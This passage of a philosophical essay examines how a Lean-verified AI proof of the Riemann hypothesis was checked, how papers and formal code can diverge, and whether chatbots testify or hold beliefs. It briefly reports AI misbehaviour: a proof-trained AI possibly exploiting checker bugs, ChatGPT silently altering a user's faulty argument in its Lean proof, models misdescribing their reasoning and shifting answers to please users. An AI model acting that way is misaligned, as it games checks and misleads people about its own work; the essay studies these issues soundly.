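A formal statement can easily be wrong. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Lean statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once, but would have much more trouble checking the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. In the company Axiom's formalization of the proof, that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. He considers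 the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This makes some sense, because a definition that left out a group would make the list incomplete and the theorem false, though a definition that was too broad might still go unnoticed.

Lean code can also prove less than people assume. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did.

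The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for the first question because its formal statement is short and older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on work that put the statement into Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The second condition excludes the trivial zeros. The third is there because Lean assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it has none. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People also combined Alpöge's theorem with earlier work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis.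 They probably could not have done this if the definition were badly wrong.

Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until the company lent him one with 96 cores. Dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann hypothesis within a day and obtained identical copies of the exported proof.

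The third question differs from the first because code can state a theorem under the right name after changing what the name means. Nobody was going to search 17 million lines for such a hidden change, so volunteers wrote a separate file that took the statement directly from Mathlib and contained none of Alpöge's code. They used two independent tools to compare that statement with the one the code proved, and the statements were the same.

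Lean has had a kernel bug that could have let a false proof through, which is why Buzzard asks the fourth question. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find another. Sutherland (2026) ran the exported proof through checkers that other people had written independently, and logged the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One checker, con-leche, went through 1,468,418 declarations in three minutes and 15 seconds. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. No checker found an error, though an older version of con-leche couldn't process one definition, and five files exceeded another checker's time limit but passed after he raised it.

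The Lean and Mathlib communities announced on November 21 that all four answers were positive and that they had "full confidence" in the proof, though a few of the slowest runs were still going the next day. Rubinstein reports that all six checkers had accepted the 76,000-line version by November 26, and that version proves exactly the same statements. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem.

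### What people still have to trust

Someone who accepts the theorem on this basis no longer has to trust Alpöge or Claude, but she does have to trust that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People can check this by reading, since the statement is one line and its definitions are in a widely used library. She also has to trust the checkers. A mistake in one wouldn't matter much, because the others would have to share it for a false proof to pass. But they all implement the same logic and use the same three axioms, so if set theory turned out to be inconsistent, the guarantee for con-leche would be worthless, as would most of modern mathematics.

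Hardware errors could also cause a wrong proof to be accepted. A stray cosmic ray is very unlikely to cause the same error on dozens of machines. A flaw shared by all the machines is harder to rule out, though it would have to make several different programs accept a wrong proof without crashing any of them.

Most people will not run the checks, so they also have to trust those who did. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run theirs, so the AI that helped find the proof also helped check it. This is less worrying because other people can repeat their work. They published their files, scripts or logs, and Sutherland estimates that con-leche runs in under four minutes on a fast machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

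Much of this trust is empirical, as Tymoczko said, but so is trust in human referees, which is often less secure. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on extensive computation, and after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that produced a formal proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability".

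Not everyone thinks this amounts to knowledge. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that people have verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He says that, by the standard of methodological skepticism, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Few mathematicians would meet that standard for most of the theorems they use, and Hardwig's layman, who relies on experts, would not meet it for anything an expert had told him. It seems better to say that Friedman knows these results but doesn't yet understand them as he would after studying them.

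### When the written proof is a different proof

Many AI-generated results come with both a paper and Lean code. The code doesn't necessarily show that the paper is correct, though readers may assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that compiled, but it had silently replaced the factorization with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the user's argument is still wrong.

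Their main case is more serious. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI claimed in a paper that it can, and published a formal proof in Lean alongside it. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean proof and found several differences.

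One difference between the paper and the Lean code is in the estimate in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an equation and its first m derivatives. The paper's version requires control over m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the code's version uses m + 5. The paper relies on a series whose terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and the code on one whose terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, so the code proves a weaker estimate by a somewhat different argument. The code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, which doesn't imply the paper's bound.

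Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. But they argue that the paper's lemmas and arguments still need ordinary peer review. A mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives, for example, is relying on an intermediate result that Lean never checked.

They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop), which no program can solve. This rules out a method that works for every text, but it has little bearing on whether people can find the discrepancies in one particular paper. When they asked ChatGPT to look at Lemma 8.6, it pointed out the discrepancy there in less than four minutes.

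Even a formal theorem that matches the paper may not be the one people hoped for. Hales lists the Navier–Stokes result as a *forced* blowup, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through "a controversial loophole".

As Torres notes, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no written version yet for the code to contradict. Once someone writes a readable account, it may not match the code. The account could then give a wrong reason for the hypothesis, even though Lean has verified that the hypothesis is true.

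### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

In December 2026 the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede criticized the new proof in an essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The quotation marks are theirs. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A proof is supposed to justify belief in a theorem in a special way. It gives a mathematician reasons that are not testimony, so that in principle she can check it by herself and needn't trust anyone.
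2. It can do this only if it is intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that they can communicate and discuss them.
3. The AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis is neither.
4. So it doesn't do what a proof is supposed to do.

None of this depends on doubting the code. De Toffoli and Duede describe ordinary proofs as often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions and "peppered with small mistakes". The usual explanation of why such proofs still work is that someone could in principle convert them into complete formal ones, so many people regard formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-generated formal proofs might lead mathematicians to choose another ideal.

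One objection is that a formal derivation can be a proof even if nobody ever reads it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, on which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B". This definition doesn't mention readers. De Toffoli and Duede can answer that Hilbert defined something useful for logic, but not what mathematicians had been exchanging for two thousand years. Both sides seem to be right about their own notion of proof, but choosing one notion over the other won't tell anyone what the Lean code is good for.

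The more interesting disagreement is about the second step. The exported proof has more than 61 billion characters. A person reading 20 characters a second without sleeping would need almost a century, so nobody can check it alone in any ordinary sense. But if Duede and Davey are right, someone who uses a proof checker can still know the theorem a priori. Duede could hold both views if a person can know a theorem a priori without having what the essay calls a proof. In that case, justification doesn't require intelligibility, though something else that mathematicians want does.

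The third step may also become less true over time. At 50 lines a page, the 76,000-line version would fill about 1,500 pages of terse code. It would be very hard to read, but that is no longer an absurd length for specialists to work through. Whether a proof is intelligible depends partly on how much work people, and perhaps machines, have put into it since it first appeared.

Intelligibility doesn't guarantee correctness either. On the same day that Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft, as Torres notes. But within about eight hours, readers had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. People could understand and discuss Masullo's draft more easily than the Lean code,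 but it didn't give them a good reason to believe the hypothesis.

It seems best to treat certainty and understanding as separate goods. A proof can provide either without much of the other, and certainty alone is worth a lot. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These conclusions now hold unconditionally, and mathematicians can use them without understanding Alpöge's argument. "Empty" is therefore too strong, but De Toffoli and Duede are right that something important is missing.

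### What mathematicians want besides certainty

A proof that nobody has read does not give people an understanding of the result. The mathematician William Thurston thought that the controversy over the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. In a 1994 essay, he wrote that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof".

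Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example of what a proof can add. If two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 is 2² + 1² and 13 is 3² + 2², and 5 × 13 = 65, which is 4² + 7². One proof just multiplies everything out:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who remembers some algebra can verify this, but the formula seems to come from nowhere. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each has a *norm*, a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is the norm of one of these numbers, so multiplying two such sums gives another norm, which is also a sum of two squares. The two proofs make the theorem equally certain, but the second connects it to ideas that mathematicians use throughout number theory.

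Avigad argues that understanding consists of abilities, such as seeing why a proof takes the steps it does or adapting it to a new problem. He thinks researchers can study these abilities in students, communities or neural networks. On this view, something might understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians often show that they understand a proof by simplifying it, as Richard Dedekind did when he published four versions of one of his. Working with Claude, Sernau and his colleagues made Alpöge's proof more than 200 times shorter in five days. Some of that may have been routine removal of repetition, and none of it helps a mathematician who can't follow either version.

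Another of Avigad's points explains why people have found it hard to separate the two goods. Mathematicians traditionally became confident in a proof by understanding it, because checking every formal step would have been far too long and fragile a process. Proof assistants can now check those steps, so mathematicians can be confident in a proof before anyone has learned anything from it.

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, had predicted such a case in August, when he wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He describes five stages in solving a problem: generating a proof, verifying it, writing it up so that others can follow it, getting the community to digest and accept it, and making it part of the standard theory that textbooks teach. AI speeds up the first two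 stages far more than the last two, so he expects proofs to pile up between them.

Tao doesn't think polished writing by AI would solve this. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. An AI-written text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. This problem may be temporary, since a model could presumably learn to mark the hard steps, and Tao expects AI exposition to improve. His argument is stronger for the later stages, because they consist of other people changing how they think.

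The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through the first two stages by November 21. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least "digested" of three results announced on the same day. The third stage has begun. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems, that aims to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. Lean has checked the whole proof, but the guide so far deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove outright.

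On September 11, two months before the Riemann proof, Tao and other Fields medallists, 25 in all, had published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Tao's August essay explains how the proxy could fail. In the past, a person who solved a hard problem usually had to develop new ideas, and then taught them to others, so counting solved problems was a fair way to measure progress. If a company can solve a problem without anyone learning the ideas, the count goes up and understanding may not. (Who should be named as the author of such a solution is a separate dispute.)

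The harm depends on whether people study the proof after it is announced. The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that would tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians would stop looking for proofs, and proofs are where new methods come from. A Lean proof is better than such a machine because it contains the methods, even if people have to work to extract them. But that work takes time and skill, and the people who could do it may prefer to work on open problems.

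Attempts to simplify a proof can also achieve less than mathematicians hoped. In 1997 four mathematicians published a simpler proof of the four-color theorem, but it still needed a computer to check 633 arrangements of regions. Alpöge expects his own argument to become far simpler, and has said that he will try to understand it and write it up properly.

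## Whether an AI system can testify or know

Lean checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to take Claude's word for it. Most answers from AI systems come with no such check. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Mongolia has to decide whether to believe the answer. This may have more in common with reading a gauge than with being told something by another person, though it looks a lot like being told.

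### Taking someone's word and reading a gauge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which one person tells something to another, in or out of a courtroom. Ana testifies when she tells her passengers that there is enough fuel. She invites them to believe it on her word, so they can ask how she knows, and they can blame her if she had no good grounds. Ana herself infers the fuel level from the position of the gauge's needle, without taking anyone's word for it. If the gauge is wrong, she may be annoyed, but it would make no sense to blame it.

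*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) describes this difference in terms that Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig. An informant is a speaker whose word people engage with, while a thermometer is only a source of information. A person can be both. A man who walks in with a dripping umbrella is a source of information about the weather before he speaks, and he becomes an informant when he says that it's raining.

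A chatbot behaves like an informant in that it answers in sentences, gives reasons when challenged and often withdraws a claim when corrected. Most philosophers of testimony would still not call it one, according to Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. He finds three reasons in their work. First, a chatbot doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. Second, nobody can assess it as a rational and responsible agent. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. Third, on the usual view, people can rely on a machine but can't trust it, because it can't betray them.

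The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements when no one is. A talk to the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) applied the same label to ChatGPT. Fricker thinks a passenger who learns that a machine is speaking still has grounds for believing the announcement. That seems right for trains, because somebody at the railway decided what the machine would say. The same reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, since nobody decided what it would say about Mongolia.

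### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that this affects what people may believe. They start from the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that a speaker who claims something commits herself to defending it with reasons and to accepting what follows from it. Someone who says that an object is pure copper is committed to saying that it conducts electricity and that it isn't aluminium. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire doesn't really mean it, because he doesn't see that he ought to run.

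The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To assert something is to act, and the speaker is responsible for the act. Other people may demand her reasons and criticize her if they are bad.
2. So nothing can make assertions unless people can hold it responsible for what it does.
3. People can't hold machines responsible for what they do.
4. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
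5. Such outputs give nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for them.

Someone who vouches for a machine takes responsibility for the quality of its output so that others can rely on it. Sparrow and Flenady think this leaves a "testimony gap", because a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless someone vouches for it, but whoever does so may have to answer for claims she cannot check. They think people rarely notice the gap because someone, such as a manufacturer or regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before others use it.

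They compare AI systems to a parrot that Brandom often discusses. It has learned to squawk "That is red!" reliably whenever it sees something red. A person who says the same words has applied a concept and is committed to saying that the thing is colored and not green, while the parrot is committed to nothing. Brandom says that the parrot works at most as a measuring instrument, which labels red things without describing them.

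The parrot is a poor analogy for a language model, which can explain at length what follows from something being red. Sparrow and Flenady concede in a footnote that ChatGPT can sometimes do this, but they write that it can't stop when a light turns red or be held responsible for failing to. The objection about stopping is weak, because driverless cars stop at red lights and an engineer could connect one to a language model. So the case against the machine depends mainly on responsibility.

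### Whether a speaker has to be open to blame

Sparrow and Flenady say nobody can hold a machine responsible because it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if we can imagine her feeling remorse. They say people recognize remorse in faces, voices and bodies, so nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet was really sorry. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but add that their argument works with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

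*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) discusses a more precise test proposed by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who think a speaker can make assertions only if its listeners can sanction it for bad ones. For this to be possible, listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. People do keep track of how accurate chatbots are, and developers train some models on human ratings, which arguably makes those models sensitive to their credibility. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that losing credibility could harm. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after its complaint button has been pressed enough times. Nobody has punished the thermometer, and retraining a model looks similar.

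In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) credit ChatGPT with a mind. They think it would be natural to add that it has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it, and that people can reasonably judge it morally. But nobody has shown that a language model loses anything it cares about when it makes a false claim. For now, Sparrow and Flenady seem to be right that people can't hold these systems responsible.

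It is less clear that assertion requires responsibility. In an example from Williams and Bayne, someone asks a toddler what she did today, she says "zoo!", and the listener concludes that she went to the zoo. Nobody holds toddlers responsible for the accuracy of their reports. If she has asserted something, a speaker can make assertions without being responsible for them. If she hasn't, her listener has still learned where she was, so words can give someone a reason for belief without being an assertion. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that the listener supplies the reason, by inferring from her answer and what he knows about toddlers that she probably went to the zoo. But then users can also infer from a chatbot's answer and what they know about chatbots that the answer is probably true.

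Other theories of assertion don't mention blame. Paul Grice thought a speaker must intend her listener to believe something partly because he recognizes that intention. Chatbots may well fail this test too. Some philosophers hold that assertions have the function of producing true beliefs, and a chatbot trained to be informative might pass that test. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that asserting something requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker, but that systems that make no assertions may still transmit knowledge in another way.

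Even if an AI system can assert something, it may not be able to answer for it. Chatbots often say they are sorry when a user corrects them. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots able to make assertions might still lack the agency and social standing that an apology requires.

### What vouching adds

The last step, from "not testimony" to "no reason to believe", is the most doubtful. Brandom doesn't go that far. In a footnote that Sparrow and Flenady discuss, he allows that a listener can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because squawks and red things reliably go together. The listener reasons from the fact that the parrot squawked, whereas with a human speaker he could also use what she said as a premise of his own.

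This makes little practical difference for a parrot that says only one sentence. It matters more for a chatbot, which constantly produces sentences that nobody has tested. To judge a new answer by the chatbot's record, a user has to decide which earlier answers were of the same kind, and this is the generality problem again.

Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person can watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something and form beliefs on that basis. They add only that she is then responsible for those beliefs. Near the end of their paper, they also concede that whoever vouches for a machine needn't always be able to explain how it works, and that it may be enough that a person whose peers respect her judgement has observed it to be reliable over time. This comes close to computational reliabilism, since the machine's record justifies the beliefs and vouching extends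 that justification to people who haven't seen the record.

Suppose a woman alone on an island has a program that predicts the tides. She checks its predictions against the sea every day for a year, and they are always right. She has an excellent reason to believe tomorrow's prediction, though nobody has vouched for it. If we say that she vouches for it to herself, "vouching" means little more than believing something on good grounds.

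Vouching without a record, on the other hand, does little to support a claim. If a manager who has never tested a program says he will answer for its results, his staff know whom to blame but have hardly any more reason to believe the results. Sparrow and Flenady would not count him as a proper voucher, since they usually expect a voucher to have some way of telling whether the machine is working. They also say that a voucher who defends herself with "the machine said so" is only asking to be excused. To justify the claim, she would have to give her reasons for relying on the machine.

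So vouching matters most where people depend on one another. Ana's passengers haven't spent a year watching her gauge, but they can take her word that it works and question her about it. Sparrow and Flenady also want the wider community to be able to assess how people use a machine. If the police arrest members of an over-policed minority based on a program's predictions, the program's good record doesn't settle whether the police should use it.

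People can also seem to vouch for something without having considered it. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that readers care about the mind behind the words, so nobody should share a language model's text as if a person had written it. Suppose Ana has a chatbot write a message to her passengers and sends it without reading it. The message is "There's plenty of fuel, I checked," and the passengers will take her word for it. Even if the chatbot were usually accurate about fuel, the claim that Ana checked would still be false.

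### A teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches

Even if chatbots have no beliefs, and therefore no knowledge, people might still be able to learn from them. Jennifer Lackey, who also criticized Bird's account of group knowledge, has a well-known counterexample to the claim that a speaker can't pass on knowledge she doesn't have. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of her book of that name, describes Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Stella believes in creationism and thinks evolution is false, but she recognizes that the evidence against her view is overwhelming. She teaches her pupils evolutionary theory, and they believe her.

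Lackey thinks the pupils now know something that their teacher doesn't, since Stella doesn't believe what she told them. Lackey holds that a listener learns from the speaker's words, whereas many philosophers had held that he learns from the speaker's beliefs, which the words only convey. In *Learning from Words*, another review of the book, Zimmerman (2008) writes that Lackey thinks a speaker's statements can give listeners knowledge if they are reliable, safe and sensitive. A statement is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the speaker would not have made it had it been false. Stella's lesson meets these conditions because she teaches what the scientific evidence supports, whatever she privately believes.

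Some critics reply that Stella must have learned the theory from someone, and that this person, or someone further back, did know it. She would then be passing on knowledge she lacks herself. This reply also fits a chatbot that names the capital of Mongolia, since plenty of people know the answer and have written it down, but it doesn't fit a system that predicts the shape of a protein nobody has studied. If users can gain knowledge from that prediction, it didn't come from someone who already had it.

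Matteo Baggio calls the general rules behind this worry counter-closure principles. Under these principles, roughly, a listener can't get knowledge or understanding from a source that lacks it. This is clearly too strong as a rule about every source, because people get knowledge from fuel gauges. It is more plausible as a rule about testimony, but then anyone who denies that chatbots testify can't use it to show that nobody learns from them.

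Unlike a chatbot, Stella has plenty of beliefs and intentions, and her statements are reliable because she decided to teach what the evidence supports. So the example shows that a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing the particular thing she says, but not that a source with no beliefs could do so. Lackey limits testimony to persons, because only they have "all sorts of different intentions, desires, goals, motives". Motives can make a speaker misleading, so listeners have good reason to treat a person's word differently from a thermometer's reading. But that is no reason to think that reliable statements without motives behind them can't give anyone knowledge.

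### Between an instrument and a witness

Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. Philip Nickel suggests that a machine may speak on someone's behalf, like an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but her father is responsible for them. This account works well when an organization takes responsibility for everything a system says, as when a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines, a case Mitchell Green and Jan Michel discuss. But when a general chatbot answers a question about Mongolia, it is usually hard to say who has the father's role, as Williams and Bayne point out.

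Fintan Mallory thinks people who converse with chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that on his view there is no deep difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". Children don't acquire the ability to assert things all at once, so we should allow for speakers that have only some of the relevant abilities, or have them only partly. Toddlers and chatbots are both examples, though their abilities differ. A chatbot is much better than a toddler at defending a claim, but it can't see or touch most of what it talks about.

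Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". An output belongs to it if it states that something is so, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it comes across to people as human speech would. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much. He would rather treat an AI system *as if* it were a human witness, the way scientists use a model, and keep in mind where the comparison fails. It fails, for example, where language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them.

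Bell's suggestion seems more useful. A new label doesn't help anyone decide when to believe the things it applies to, and Freiman's last condition concerns how an answer sounds, which has little to do with whether it is true. But someone who treats a chatbot as a witness will think to ask what could mislead it, including a tendency to agree with the questioner, which lawyers have long worried about in witnesses.

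### Whether a system believes what it says

Whether the system itself knows anything remains unsettled. On the traditional analysis of knowledge, it would need beliefs, and philosophers disagree about what beliefs are. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, think disputes about these systems' abilities come from deep disagreements about language and cognition, so better models alone are unlikely to end the disputes.

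One common view, which Cappelen and Dever quote from Robert Stalnaker, defines belief by what it does. Roughly, a person believes something if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if that belief and her others were true. Someone who wants to stay dry and believes that it is raining takes an umbrella. Functionalists hold that anything that plays this role is a belief, whether it is in a brain or a computer. Suppose a travel program has the goal of getting a customer to Paris, receives a notice that her flight is cancelled, and books a train. It has done roughly what a travel agent who believed the flight was cancelled would do.

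There is also some evidence of belief-like states inside the models. Williams and Bayne describe a 2024 study of two LLaMA language models by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found directions in the models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, so what the researchers found wasn't a mere by-product. Other researchers urge caution about such results, and some of them think a model's internal states can resemble beliefs to varying degrees. Williams and Bayne conclude that these states are probably "at least somewhat belief-like".

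Cappelen and Dever rely on neither functionalism nor research of this kind. The relevant part of their argument is short:

1. ChatGPT understands many of the questions people ask it, and answers them correctly.
2. If something can be relied on for correct answers to many different questions about a subject, it knows things about that subject.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has knowledge and beliefs.

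By similar steps they conclude that ChatGPT has intentions and goals, can reason, and is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They leave out consciousness because they consider it too hard a subject and perhaps not a single thing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes their book as an exception because it defends machine minds so broadly.

They respond well to two bad arguments against machine minds. The first is that a language model is "just autocomplete". It may well be autocomplete, but that doesn't show it is nothing more, just as a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but is still worth a hundred dollars. The second is that models make bizarre mistakes. Children also invent things and refuse to defend them, and nobody concludes that children have no beliefs.

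Their own argument has a weak point, though. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct results for a wide variety of calculations, but hardly anyone thinks it believes that 7 × 8 is 56. Cappelen and Dever could say that a calculator doesn't *answer* questions, because it doesn't understand them. That reply depends on the claim that ChatGPT does understand them, which skeptics deny. Cappelen and Dever think anyone can observe that it does, as people observe understanding in one another without examining anyone's neurons. But the two cases aren't quite alike, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a model would probably sound as if it had beliefs whether it had any or not.

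*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that generative systems have "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended", which is too strong as a description of how they behave. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT about a bag with 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT was 99.9 percent confident that a marble picked at random was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence dropped to zero.

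But the objection has some merit. A model that accepts a correction from one user may repeat the mistake to the next. A hint from the user can also change its answer, as it often did in Young's tests. If a model gives opposite answers to two people who lean opposite ways, it is hard to say which answer it believes. A human flatterer does the same, but people normally assume he is hiding his own opinion.

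It may therefore be better to ask whether a model believes a particular claim than whether it has beliefs in general. A model gives Paris as the capital of France however the question is phrased, and uses that fact when planning a trip. Saying that it believes this seems about as apt as saying that a dog believes its bowl is in the kitchen. The model may have no belief about a question if its answer changes with the wording.

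Asking the model whether it has beliefs won't help much. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where models' statements about their own minds come from. A model asked whether it is conscious usually outputs a denial. The standard denial was almost absent from the huge body of text that models first learn from, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later in training. The denial therefore comes from those dialogues, and different dialogues would presumably have produced a different answer. Šekrst argues that such a statement is evidence about a model's mind only if it meets conditions of reference and causation. Roughly, the statement must be about the model's own state, and that state must have helped cause it.

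*The Inconsistency Critique* objects that people accept a chatbot's word about facts but categorically dismiss what it says about itself. People have a good reason to treat the two differently, however. They can check what a chatbot says about France against other sources and build up a record of its accuracy. They can't do the same for what it says about itself, because no one has an independent list of its inner states.

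### Whether its beliefs would be knowledge

Even if a model truly believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, it may not know this, because knowledge also requires justification. A skeptic will say that a language model has no evidence about Mongolia because it has never seen Mongolia or anything else.

Cappelen and Dever reject the obvious reply, that somebody told the model during training, because a model doesn't yet understand English when its training begins, and nobody can tell something to a listener who understands nothing. They suggest instead that the model's inclination to say "Ulaanbaatar" is itself evidence for that answer, and they compare it to a speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers can tell at once that "friendly milk will countermand my trousers" is grammatical, though absurd, and that "uranium slither quickly" isn't. They may not be able to state the rule,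 but long exposure to English has made their feeling for it a good guide to what is grammatical.

The analogy is only partly convincing. Whether an English sentence is grammatical depends largely on what English speakers find acceptable, so it isn't surprising that their feelings about it are accurate. But which city is the capital of Mongolia doesn't depend on what anyone is inclined to say. A model may also be inclined to give a particular answer when it is only guessing, and some leading models guess often. Cappelen and Dever are also tentative, and allow that models may have evidence only in an extended sense of the word.

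According to process reliabilism, a model's beliefs about capital cities are justified if the process that produces them nearly always yields true ones, even if the model can't point to any evidence. On this view, a model with beliefs could know a good deal about well-tested subjects and little about others.

An internalist would ask whether the model has access to reasons for its claim. Cappelen and Dever point out that ChatGPT can give reasons. When it said that the Velvet Underground influenced punk rock, it cited the band's abrasive sound, its lyrics and the groups it inspired. Those are good reasons to believe the claim, but they may not be why ChatGPT made it. Models can misdescribe their own reasoning, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had carried the one in a sum it had done another way. So an internalist should be much slower than a reliabilist to say that a model knows something,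 however well it argues.

### What difference it makes to the user

A user who wants to know whether an answer is true usually doesn't have to settle whether an AI system can testify or know, because the system's reliability matters more than whether it has beliefs. The question can still matter in two ways.

Whether a chatbot's answer counts as testimony may affect whether a user may believe it without evidence that the chatbot is reliable. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, gives the example of a new neighbor who tells a woman that the main road is closed. She has never met him and has no evidence about his honesty either way. Reductionists about testimony say that she needs some positive reason to think he is reliable. Anti-reductionists say that she may believe him as long as she has no reason to doubt him. If a chatbot's answer is testimony, an anti-reductionist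 might apply the same rule to it. If it is more like an instrument reading, the user would presumably need to know something about the instrument.

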